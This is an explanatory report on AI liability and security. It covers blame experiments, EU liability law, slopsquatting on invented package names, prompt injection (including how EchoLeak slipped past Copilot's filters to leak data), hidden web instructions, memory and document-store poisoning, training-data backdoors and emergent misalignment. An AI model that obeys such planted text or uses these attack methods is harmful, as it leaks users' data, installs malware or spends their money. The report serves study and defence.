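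Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the criminal method. Their blame ratings were almost the same whether the AI was trying to carry out Brown's harmless request or seeking influence for itself, although AI safety researchers would consider the second much more alarming. Even when the AI chose the method, Brown's average blame rating was about 50, so participants did not treat an innocent request as a complete excuse.

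The participants' ratings of the developer are the most relevant to Krueger's objection. In one story the developer ignored its test results, and in the other it had not done enough testing. It wanted no harm in either, but participants gave it a blame rating of about 80 in both. This supports the commenters' claim that people blame negligent companies for harms nobody intended. It does not settle whether the word "accident" softens that blame, because the stories never used the word. Testing that would require giving people the same facts with different labels.

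When the AI had chosen to hack, adding the developer also lowered the rating for how far Brown caused the loss from 51 to 38, and his blame rating from 50 to 36. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. When Brown had ordered the hack, neither of these two ratings of him changed significantly. It seems that having another human at fault can reduce the blame placed on a careless user, but not on a user who commits a crime deliberately.

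The comparison has some weaknesses because it is between two separate experiments. In the version with the developer, Brown also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse, and the story left out his plans for a political campaign. Participants in that experiment were also older, with an average age of 46 rather than 38. The falls in Brown's cause and blame ratings were only just statistically significant.

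Small changes in the description can also affect the ratings. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown made the same harmless request as before, but his rating as a cause was only 25. People may divide responsibility among however many parties a story mentions. If so, a company could make its customers look more or less responsible by changing how it describes its product.

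The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it. Participants rated him 84 as a cause and the AI 56. They had also rated him higher than the AI when he gave the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less free than humans to refuse an order.

Stories like these tell participants exactly who did what and why. Real investigators have to find that out and may disagree, as in the dispute over blame for an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ratings also don't show how someone would act as a juror or customer. All five experiments used the same kind of crime, and the story in which Brown ordered the hack called him "a malicious user", which may have raised his ratings. Above all, the ratings describe what people think, which may differ from what they ought to think or what a court would decide.

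### Who pays when someone exploits a defect

None of the experiments included an outside attacker. EU product liability law has a rule for cases in which an attacker exploits a product's defect. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products, including software. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

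The directive covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered products from that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so no judgments yet show how courts will apply it to AI.

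Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party's act or omission also helped cause the damage. *Product liability cybersecurity vulnerability as defectiveness of a product* (2024), a legal blog post, explains that such third parties include hackers. The manufacturer remains liable when someone exploits a vulnerability that makes the product less safe than the public has a right to expect.

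Suppose an AI home assistant reads a calendar invitation from a stranger and obeys a hidden instruction to turn off the heating. The pipes freeze and burst, ruining the owner's furniture. If the assistant was defective, its manufacturer cannot reduce the owner's compensation by blaming the stranger, although national law may let the manufacturer try to recover the money from the stranger. A court may reduce the compensation if the owner was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a warning to install a security update.

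The parties would then probably argue in court about whether the assistant was defective. Under the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person has a right to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after its sale and any cybersecurity rules that affect safety. The manufacturer could argue that no assistant resists every hidden instruction, so nobody had a right to expect this one to.

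A manufacturer could also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, though countries may limit this defence. The defence looks weak for prompt injection in general, because researchers have widely documented such attacks. It might be stronger if the attack used a completely new kind of weakness.

If the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, the victim need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume that it exists, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. This could matter a great deal for AI systems, whose failures even experts may struggle to explain.

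The directive would not help Maria's employer, however, because it covers only damage suffered by individuals. That damage includes death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. The company would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other national law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

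The rule about third parties could also apply when the wrongdoer is the user. If someone tricks a chatbot into helping with an assault, the victim might sue the developer. The victim would have to persuade the court that the chatbot's failure to refuse was a defect, and the directive's articles do not mention refusals.

This approach avoids much of the dispute about labels. A court does not have to choose between the attacker and the product as the cause of a harm, because both can be causes and the manufacturer still owes the full amount. It also doesn't matter whether the system "knew" what it was doing. But compensation is different from blame, and a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution might have to pay as much as a reckless one.

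### Planning for misuse and attacks

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers before any harm occurs. Its strictest rules for products it allows on the market concern "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. Under Article 9, the provider of such a system must assess and manage the risks from its intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

The Act uses "misuse" more broadly than Google DeepMind does, to mean any use outside the system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, whether or not the user means harm. A company that sells hiring software may therefore have to plan for a manager who deliberately uses it to exclude older applicants, and for a busy one who uses its scores for a task it was not designed for.

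According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 15*, high-risk systems under the EU AI Act should withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers should also protect them against cyberattacks. The text of Article 15, which activeMind.legal quotes, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act therefore describes safeguards against attacks and accidents separately, but makes the same provider responsible for both.

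The wording about unauthorised third parties fits a stranger who hides instructions in an email, but it is a poor fit for a malicious user like Maria, whose employer authorised her to use the assistant. The duty to plan for foreseeable misuse suits her case better. But an ordinary email assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so neither article would apply to hers.

These duties have not yet taken effect, even for high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* both give these dates. Most systems on the market by those dates will fall under the rules only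 if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The delay may also affect people who seek compensation. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 15 applies, a victim might be able to invoke this presumption by showing a breach of it. Until then, the victim of an attack on a high-risk AI system will have to rely on other safety requirements or prove the defect another way.

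## The view that predictable AI errors give attackers an opening

Rules on who pays for an exploited defect matter most if defects are easy to exploit. Many security researchers think some AI errors are easy to exploit because attackers can predict them. A model may give the same wrong answer to thousands of people, and an attacker who knows the answer in advance can prepare for the next person who receives it.

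### Average-case and worst-case failure

Ordinary tests measure a system's average case, or how often it fails on typical requests. Its worst case is how it performs on the input most likely to make it fail. An attacker seldom knows that input but can search for others that are likely to cause failures.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, measured how often coding models that run on a user's own computer named software that doesn't exist. The rate was 0–10% on routine programming requests and 40–73% on requests designed to draw out made-up names. They used only 300 prompts, so the figures are rough, but the choice of prompts clearly made a large difference.

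Some attackers can choose the inputs, for example because they can use the system themselves or send it material to read. Others have to wait until an ordinary user happens to trigger the failure. Waiting also works if enough people use the system. If each try has a probability *p* of failing, the probability of at least one failure in *n* tries is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The expression in brackets is the chance that one try produces no failure. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance of no failures in *n* tries, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tries, that chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 tries to reach 95%.

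The formula assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the others. This is often untrue of AI systems. Suppose that 1% of possible questions always produce an error and the rest never do. An attacker who asks 300 randomly chosen questions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, but one who asks a single randomly chosen question 300 times has only a 1% chance, because repeating a question doesn't change whether it produces an error. After finding a question that produces an error, the attacker can reuse it and succeed every time.

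If the tries are not independent, we can infer little about 300 of them from a 1% failure rate. The chance of at least one failure could be as low as 1%, as with the repeated question, or as high as 100%, as with a system that fails on every hundredth request. Attackers can also improve their odds by learning from unsuccessful attempts, while a developer can reduce those odds by blocking an account after a few suspicious requests.

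One failure also has to be enough for the attacker's purpose, as it is for a thief who wants a single password. The same errors may ruin the plans of an attacker who needs a model to get 20 steps right in a row.

### Invented software packages

Researchers have studied this kind of opening most closely in software development. Programmers save time by downloading packages (ready-made pieces of code) from public registries, the largest of which are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either, and neither reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

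AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally this does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, describe how an attacker can change that:

1. The attacker asks a model for code and finds an invented package name in the answer.
2. The attacker uploads a harmful package to the registry under that name.
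3. Another user asks a similar question and gets the same name.
4. The user installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the user's computer.

Security researchers call this slopsquatting, from "slop", meaning poor AI output, and the older practice of squatting on names that people are likely to type by mistake. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or tamper with the model.

An invented package name may not be a plain mistake under Google DeepMind's definitions. When Spracklen and colleagues asked some models to check their own output, the models identified invented packages with about 80% accuracy, so they apparently had information that should have stopped them from recommending the packages. In the broad sense of "know", some of these errors would therefore count as misalignment if they caused harm. An attacker can exploit the errors whether they are mistakes or misalignment.

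The full study behind that article is *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which the same team prepared for the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer security conference. The team used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples, which contained 2.23 million package names. Of these names, 19.7% were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, which anyone can download. These percentages are shares of package names, so we can't infer from them what share of answers contained an invented name.

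Across all the tests, the models invented 205,474 different package names. An attacker could not easily guess which of them would come up again, so the team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times to measure how often the same name recurred. The name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, more than once in 58%, and never in 39%.

If every invented name independently had a 50% chance of returning on each try, only about one in 1,000 would return all ten times, and about one in 1,000 would never return. The real results are very different, which suggests that some invented names are chance slips and others are stable errors. An attacker can tell them apart by asking the same question a few times.

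The stable errors also persist after some obvious changes to a model's settings. Developers can make a model pick its words less randomly, which lowered the rate of invented names somewhat. But for a stable error, the false name is often the model's most likely answer, so a model that always chose the most likely word would still produce it.

### Why recurrence matters more than the average

The attack succeeds only if the AI gives a later user a name that the attacker has already registered. The number of victims is roughly the number of people who ask a relevant question, times the share who receive that name, times the share of those who install the package without checking.

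This example uses made-up figures. Suppose 100,000 people ask for help with a common task before the registry removes the attacker's package, and 10% of those who see the package's name install it. Model A often invents package names, but they are spread evenly across 100,000 possibilities. Model B rarely invents a name, but when it does, it is always the same one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
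| Answers with an invented package | 20% | 1% |
| Different names, all equally common | 100,000 | 1 |
| People who see the attacker's one name | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Expected victims | 0.02 | 100 |

Model B makes one-twentieth as many errors but gives the attacker 5,000 times as many victims. A company that chose between the models by average error rate would pick Model B and have fewer failed installations, but in this example that measure would mislead the company about its exposure to slopsquatting or any other attack that depends on predicting an error.

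An attacker could improve the odds against Model A by registering many names. *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*, by the software security company Sonatype, describes how someone registered names in bulk in August 2026, apparently by automating part of the work. Sonatype counted 846 malicious components spread over many throwaway accounts, but did not connect the names to AI inventions. With 846 names, an attacker could expect about 17 victims from Model A, still far fewer than from one name with Model B.

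### Do newer models still invent packages?

The models in the USENIX study date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov repeated much of the study in April 2026 with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, all released between October 2025 and March 2026. The test used the original questions and produced 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries.

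Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were made up, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. As a share of answers, the range was 2.2–3.4%. The one open model, from DeepSeek, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 had closed, at least among leading models.

Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models, some small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, did not exist. Such figures also depend on how researchers count. That study's rate would have been 32.3% if the researchers had wrongly counted modules that come with Python as nonexistent packages. Churilov's estimates fell by about a fifth after the November check, mostly because the earlier ones had counted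 correct code as wrong when it used a second name for a real package.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. These were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but Churilov's counts imply that they made up about 42% of the times a model named a non-existent package. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Churilov asked each model each question only once, so the results don't show how often a 2026 model repeats its own errors.

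The registries already block some of these names. PyPI's security team and the company Socket reviewed an earlier version of the list and found 53 names that an outsider could still register. Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160 in model fees. Predictable errors also help defenders, who can run the same search for the same price. But defenders have to block every useful name, because an attacker needs only one that is still free.

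These tests also leave out assistants that look up a package before recommending it. A lookup would expose an invented name that nobody had registered, but once an attacker registers the name, the lookup would find a package.

Models invent other things besides package names. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know a fact. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of admitting it did not know.

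Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on five and admits ignorance on five has a rate of 50%, although only 5% of its answers are false. The rate also doesn't measure whether a model repeats the same wrong guess each time, which is what an attacker would most want to know.

### Demonstrations and suspected attacks

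Good evidence shows that people install packages that models have invented. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes an experiment from early 2024 by Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security. Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist, and uploaded a harmless, empty package under that name. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the false installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects.

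Evidence that criminals do the same is much weaker. The most discussed case is an npm package called unused-imports, named similarly to a genuine tool, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. In October 2025, Koi Security reported that it was one of 126 malicious packages in a campaign the company named PhantomRaven, and that the packages had more than 86,000 installs in total. According to The Hacker News (2025), unused-imports accounted for 1,350 of the downloads.

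Koi Security said the person behind the campaign had chosen names that AI assistants invent. The names look like ones a model might produce, but the company published no example of a model recommending them. Durnas, who writes for the security company Aikido, calls the package a possible case of slopsquatting and says nobody can prove what the attacker intended with the name. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. These might have come from AI recommendations, old documentation, or projects that already listed the package.

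People can also make this error without AI. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, traced 88 more packages to the same source. They too call the campaign slopsquatting, but think the attacker chose some of the names in the hope that developers would leave off the first part of a longer name. An attacker could have exploited that mistake before coding assistants existed.

The campaign may not have been criminal. In March 2026 its author told Misal and Raj's company, Endor Labs, that there was no malicious intent and that the packages were meant to show organisations how vulnerable they were. Koi Security had accused the author of stealing login credentials, but Misal and Raj say that no secrets appear to have left anyone's computer. They still had good reasons to treat the packages as malware. The code collected email addresses and details of the user's system, far more than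 a test would need, and nothing in it mentioned research. The author could also change what the code did at any time and kept switching accounts.

Churilov's data are more useful here because they start from names that models are known to invent. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, about 1%. One of the new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. This is the closest case to a confirmed attack, but the uploader may have picked the name for another reason, and Churilov reports no victims. Some of the other registrations may have come from researchers or from defenders reserving a name.

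The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware, though the attackers may have chosen those names without consulting a model.

Churilov could test whether attackers register such names once they are published, because the list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public from the end of April to early November 2026. People registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones. But the test was small and would have reliably detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

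Attackers can exploit predictable AI errors with little effort, but few seem to have done so, possibly because they have easier methods. For example, the person behind Flooding Dropper published hundreds of malicious packages without, as far as anyone has reported, using a model to choose their names.

### Security flaws in AI-written code

An assistant can also give attackers an opening by writing code that works but isn't secure. According to Churilov, earlier research by Pearce and colleagues on GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, established that models write vulnerable code.

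Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant for a search box for the shop's website. The assistant writes code that pastes whatever a customer types into a command to the shop's database. Customers type "blue shoes" and get a list of shoes, so the code passes every ordinary test. An attacker types part of a database command instead, and the database runs it and returns the customer list. The search box's average-case failure rate might be close to zero, because honest customers almost never type database commands.

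This attacker does not need to register anything in advance or know that an AI system wrote the code. The hole stays open until somebody repairs it, whereas a slopsquatter has to wait for a new user to ask the right question. If a model gives the same faulty search box to thousands of shop owners, an attacker who finds the hole in one shop can also try the same text on the others. A simple test measures the share of AI-written programs that have a flaw, but not how many have the same flaw.

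A case from January 2026 shows how a single error in AI-written material can spread. Durnas reports that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found references to an npm package, react-codeshift, that did not exist. Its name combined those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The error first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, which apparently nobody had checked. Other people copied the files, and the name reached 237 software projects. Somebody also translated the instructions into Japanese, with the name included.

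Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. The package then received a few downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the instructions. A better model would not have solved this problem, because the error was now in the files. A model had to make the error only once, because people then copied it.

Programmers who read every line would catch some of these errors. Spracklen and colleagues worry that fewer programmers do this now that many build whole applications by accepting a model's suggestions, a practice known as "vibe coding". When agents install packages without asking, no programmer checks them first.

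### Invented web addresses

Models also invent web addresses. A customer might ask a chatbot for the login page of a small bank and get an address that nobody owns. A fraudster who knew that the chatbot often gave this answer could buy the address, put up a copy of the bank's page and collect passwords.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, demonstrated a similar attack with addresses on GitHub, a website where programmers share projects. Each address contains the names of the project and its owner. People usually remember only the project's name, so they may tell a coding agent to download "librepods" and leave it to fill in the owner, whose username is kavishdevar. For recently popular projects, the models they tested got the owner wrong 92% of the time.

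Spira and colleagues looked for projects that many people wanted and asked models where to find them. They could then register a wrong address that the models often gave and put a project there with hidden instructions for the agent. A model may give the right address for thousands of older projects, but an attacker can choose the worst case and target the new and popular ones that it gets wrong.

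The attack needs two defects, because the agent must go to the wrong address and then obey the instructions it finds there. Cursor CLI, a coding tool, fetched the false project in 17 of 20 attempts and carried out the instructions in six of those, so the attack succeeded in 30% of attempts. Across six coding tools, the success rate ranged from 20% to 65%. Spira and colleagues also tried the method on three general assistants that can install add-ons called skills, making ten attempts for each combination of assistant, model and attack. Success rates there ranged from 40% to 100%.

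These were demonstrations with small samples, and the researchers warned the companies before publishing. They mention ordinary websites as another possible target but tested only projects and skills. Using a fraudulent bank page would be somewhat harder, because the fraudster has to pay for the address, the company that sold it can cancel it, and a careful customer may notice that the page looks wrong. An agent that logs in for the customer might not notice. If models mainly get new or obscure names wrong, as the GitHub results suggest, customers of a small bank would be at more risk than those of a famous one.

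## How attackers cause AI systems to fail

An attacker who registers an invented package name has to wait for a model to make that error by itself. Other attackers cause the failure by supplying text that an AI system will read or learn from. They may put it in a document the system will open, in notes and files it consults in later sessions, or in its developer's training data. Only text in the training data changes the model itself.

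### Prompt injection

A language model receives one long sequence of text and predicts what comes next. When Maria asks her assistant to summarise her mail, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, her request and the emails. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to obey some parts over others. But this learned tendency sometimes fails, so a sentence in an email can influence the model as if Maria had written it.

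*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts prompt injection with the older attack in which someone types a database command into a shop's search box. Database commands have a strict form, so a programmer can check what customers type and reject anything that doesn't belong. A malicious instruction to a language model can be any ordinary sentence, and it may read just like an honest colleague's request for merger papers, so a filter that looks only at the wording can't reliably tell the two apart.

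An attack usually goes like this:

1. The attacker puts an instruction where the system is likely to find it, such as in an email or on a web page. People often can't see it, because the attacker has hidden it or placed it off the edge of the screen.
2. A legitimate user gives the system an ordinary task, and the system fetches the attacker's text while doing it.
3. The model treats the text as an order.
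4. The system uses its permissions to carry out the order, for example by opening a file or making a payment.
5. If the attacker wants information, the system also has to send it somewhere the attacker can read it.

A chatbot without tools or private data can do little in step 4 except mislead its user. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, uses "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three features: access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send data out. Maria's assistant has all three. An agent that can delete files or spend money can do serious damage even without access to private data.

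Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that security staff should assess the whole system, including its tools and permissions. A model with hidden malicious behaviour may be harmless if it has no authority to act, while one that is only occasionally fooled can cause substantial harm if it has too much authority.

Models differ greatly in how often attackers fool them. Matsuoka reports NIST tests in which agents came across planted instructions. An agent running DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out login details in 37% of the relevant trials and to download or run malware in 49%. The averages for agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were both 4%. NIST counted attempts even when the agent's tools blocked them.

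These models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The testers also did not tailor their attacks to each model, which a determined attacker might do. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes prompt injection as a problem that engineers cannot solve once and then stop working on.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal company data by sending an employee a single email, and they reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack didn't require the employee to click on anything, only to use Copilot as usual.

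Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack had to get past three safeguards. Microsoft used a filter to catch injected instructions, so the email never addressed Copilot. It read like a routine request for a colleague to gather confidential project files without mentioning the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.

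Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it did not recognise the format of this one. The employee's program then automatically tried to load the image, which sent out the address containing the secrets. The program accepted images only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passed it on to their server. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

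Copilot had no permission to send emails, but the data got out because the program displaying its answers loaded images. Few people would think of loading images as a permission to act, and a company that listed only Copilot's official tools could have missed it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in everyday use, though the only known attacks were the researchers' own demonstrations.

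*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier attack on the same product. In February 2024, a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and add what it found to a link, in characters the user couldn't see. The data left the company only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but EchoLeak later achieved much the same result without a click.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

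Anyone can put instructions for AI systems on a website and wait for an agent to visit. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2–3 billion web pages each month. Google's researchers searched for typical phrases, used a model to sort the results by intent, and checked them by hand. Most of the initial matches were in articles about prompt injection.

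Many of the genuine cases were harmless. Some website owners jokingly told AI systems to change their tone, or asked them to add useful context to a summary. Others tried to get assistants to recommend their business, or sent unwanted agents to a page that never finished loading. A few pages were designed to steal data, and several contained commands for agents to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and found few signs of attackers using the advanced methods researchers had published.

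The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so a fairly small number of new pages could account for the rise. The archive leaves out most social media, where people have also found injected text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says the open web is slowly filling with "traps" for AI agents. That fairly describes the trend, but Google's examples suggest many of the traps are pranks or experiments.

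Some attackers want money. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammers hid text in the page to convince any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known attempt of this kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker.

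Unit 42 rates these attacks by what the attacker wants, from producing nonsense answers at the low end to destroying data at the high end. It chose this method because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed. A "critical" rating therefore means the attack would be very harmful if it succeeded, but it may have little chance of succeeding.

Reports in July 2026 described a fraud aimed at agents that can make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a website with fake instructions for a piece of Python software. The fraudster had filled the site with search terms so that agents looking for help with the software would find it. Hidden text told agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, either by card or with a similar amount of cryptocurrency. The fraudster's GitHub account linked to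 nine similar websites.

Zscaler tested the page on 26 models, using an agent that could make simulated payments without a spending limit. Four of them paid. The real cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so Zscaler suspects the payments came from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person.

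The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the attacks caused financial losses. An AI system wrote that text, and Zscaler's report does not support the claim. The websites and the attempted fraud were real, but the only confirmed payments by AI agents took place in Zscaler's test.

Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a website where people track their cryptocurrency. Hidden text, meant for AI systems, described the fake as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted this claim when the researchers also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the claim when given the fake alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. A model's resistance to an attack therefore depends partly on what other content it is given.

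### Poisoned memory and document stores

Many assistants keep notes about their users, and many companies give their AI systems a shared store of documents. An attacker who gets text into either can influence the system long after the email or web page that carried it is gone. When the system reads the text in a later session, it may no longer have a record of where the text came from.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on three AI agents that worked together on reports for a company's board. They added a document to the agents' shared store that looked like an official compliance policy. It led the agents to include customers' identification numbers in the reports, which the company's rules forbade. The document contained no phrase such as "ignore your instructions", so there was little for a filter to detect.

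The team wrote 70 documents of this kind for finance and health care. In 59 of the 65 valid tests, the agents cited the planted document as their authority and then followed it. In simulations of repeated use, the agents' safety score fell to about a fifth of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there for the rest of the 20 sessions. The attacker needs permission to upload documents, which an employee or supplier may have but a stranger usually does not.

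Attackers may not need to plant much text. Ahad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which as few as five documents controlled over 90% of a system's targeted answers. In another experiment, about ten false records among the 110 in an agent's memory led the agent to retrieve harmful material about 48% of the time.

Planted text can also spread. Matsuoka describes laboratory attacks in which AI email assistants stored a malicious message and passed it to others. In another experiment, a single message changed an agent's saved settings, and the agent then infected other agents. Deleting the original message would not have stopped the attack, because the agents had already saved the instructions.

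The best evidence from outside laboratories concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies had added "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary of the page but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, mostly by examining links in emails. All 31 companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products.

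The assistant receives this text as a message from its own user, so even a model that always ranked its user's orders above a stranger's would mistake the stranger's order for the user's. People can protect themselves if they know to check what their assistant has saved.

Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. Some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on Microsoft's own assistant. Microsoft also gives an invented example of a finance chief who spends millions on a cloud service after an assistant's biased recommendation, but the report identifies nobody who lost money. The danger is still clear, since some of the prompts promoted health and financial websites, and free software lets any company add such a button.

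### Poisoned training data

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it a useful assistant or prepare it for a particular job. Someone who slips harmful examples into the training data for either stage can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual word.

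Many researchers had assumed that attackers would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they are usually trained on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave the larger models more data.

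The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger while still writing normally without it.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. For the largest model, they made up this share of the training data:

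*250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%*

An earlier study assumed that attackers controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length. The new result makes the attack look much more practical, because one person could easily write 250 documents.

Anthropic warns in its account of the study that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Gibberish output is only a nuisance, and earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or that get past its safety training. Anthropic also thinks that attackers struggle most with getting their chosen documents into a developer's training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer.

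Souly and colleagues created a more harmful backdoor by fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. A malicious user who knew the trigger could use it to get past the refusals. But to plant the backdoor, an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor that supplies it.

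### Emergent misalignment

A model can also learn harmful behaviour that does not appear in its training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

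The model also started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

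The flawed code alone did not cause this effect. When the researchers used the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples, such as for a class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. They suspect that the model picks up on the assistant's apparent intent in the examples, which looks malicious when the assistant gives people flawed code without warning them. One possible explanation is that the same features inside a model drive many kinds of bad behaviour, so strengthening them for one task affects the model's behaviour on others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the explanation is still contested, partly because researchers have tested their theories on different models and data.

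Betley and colleagues point out that someone could use the effect deliberately, for example by poisoning a company's training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) calls it "an easy path for bad actors", but adds that other researchers have found quick ways to make such models behave properly again.

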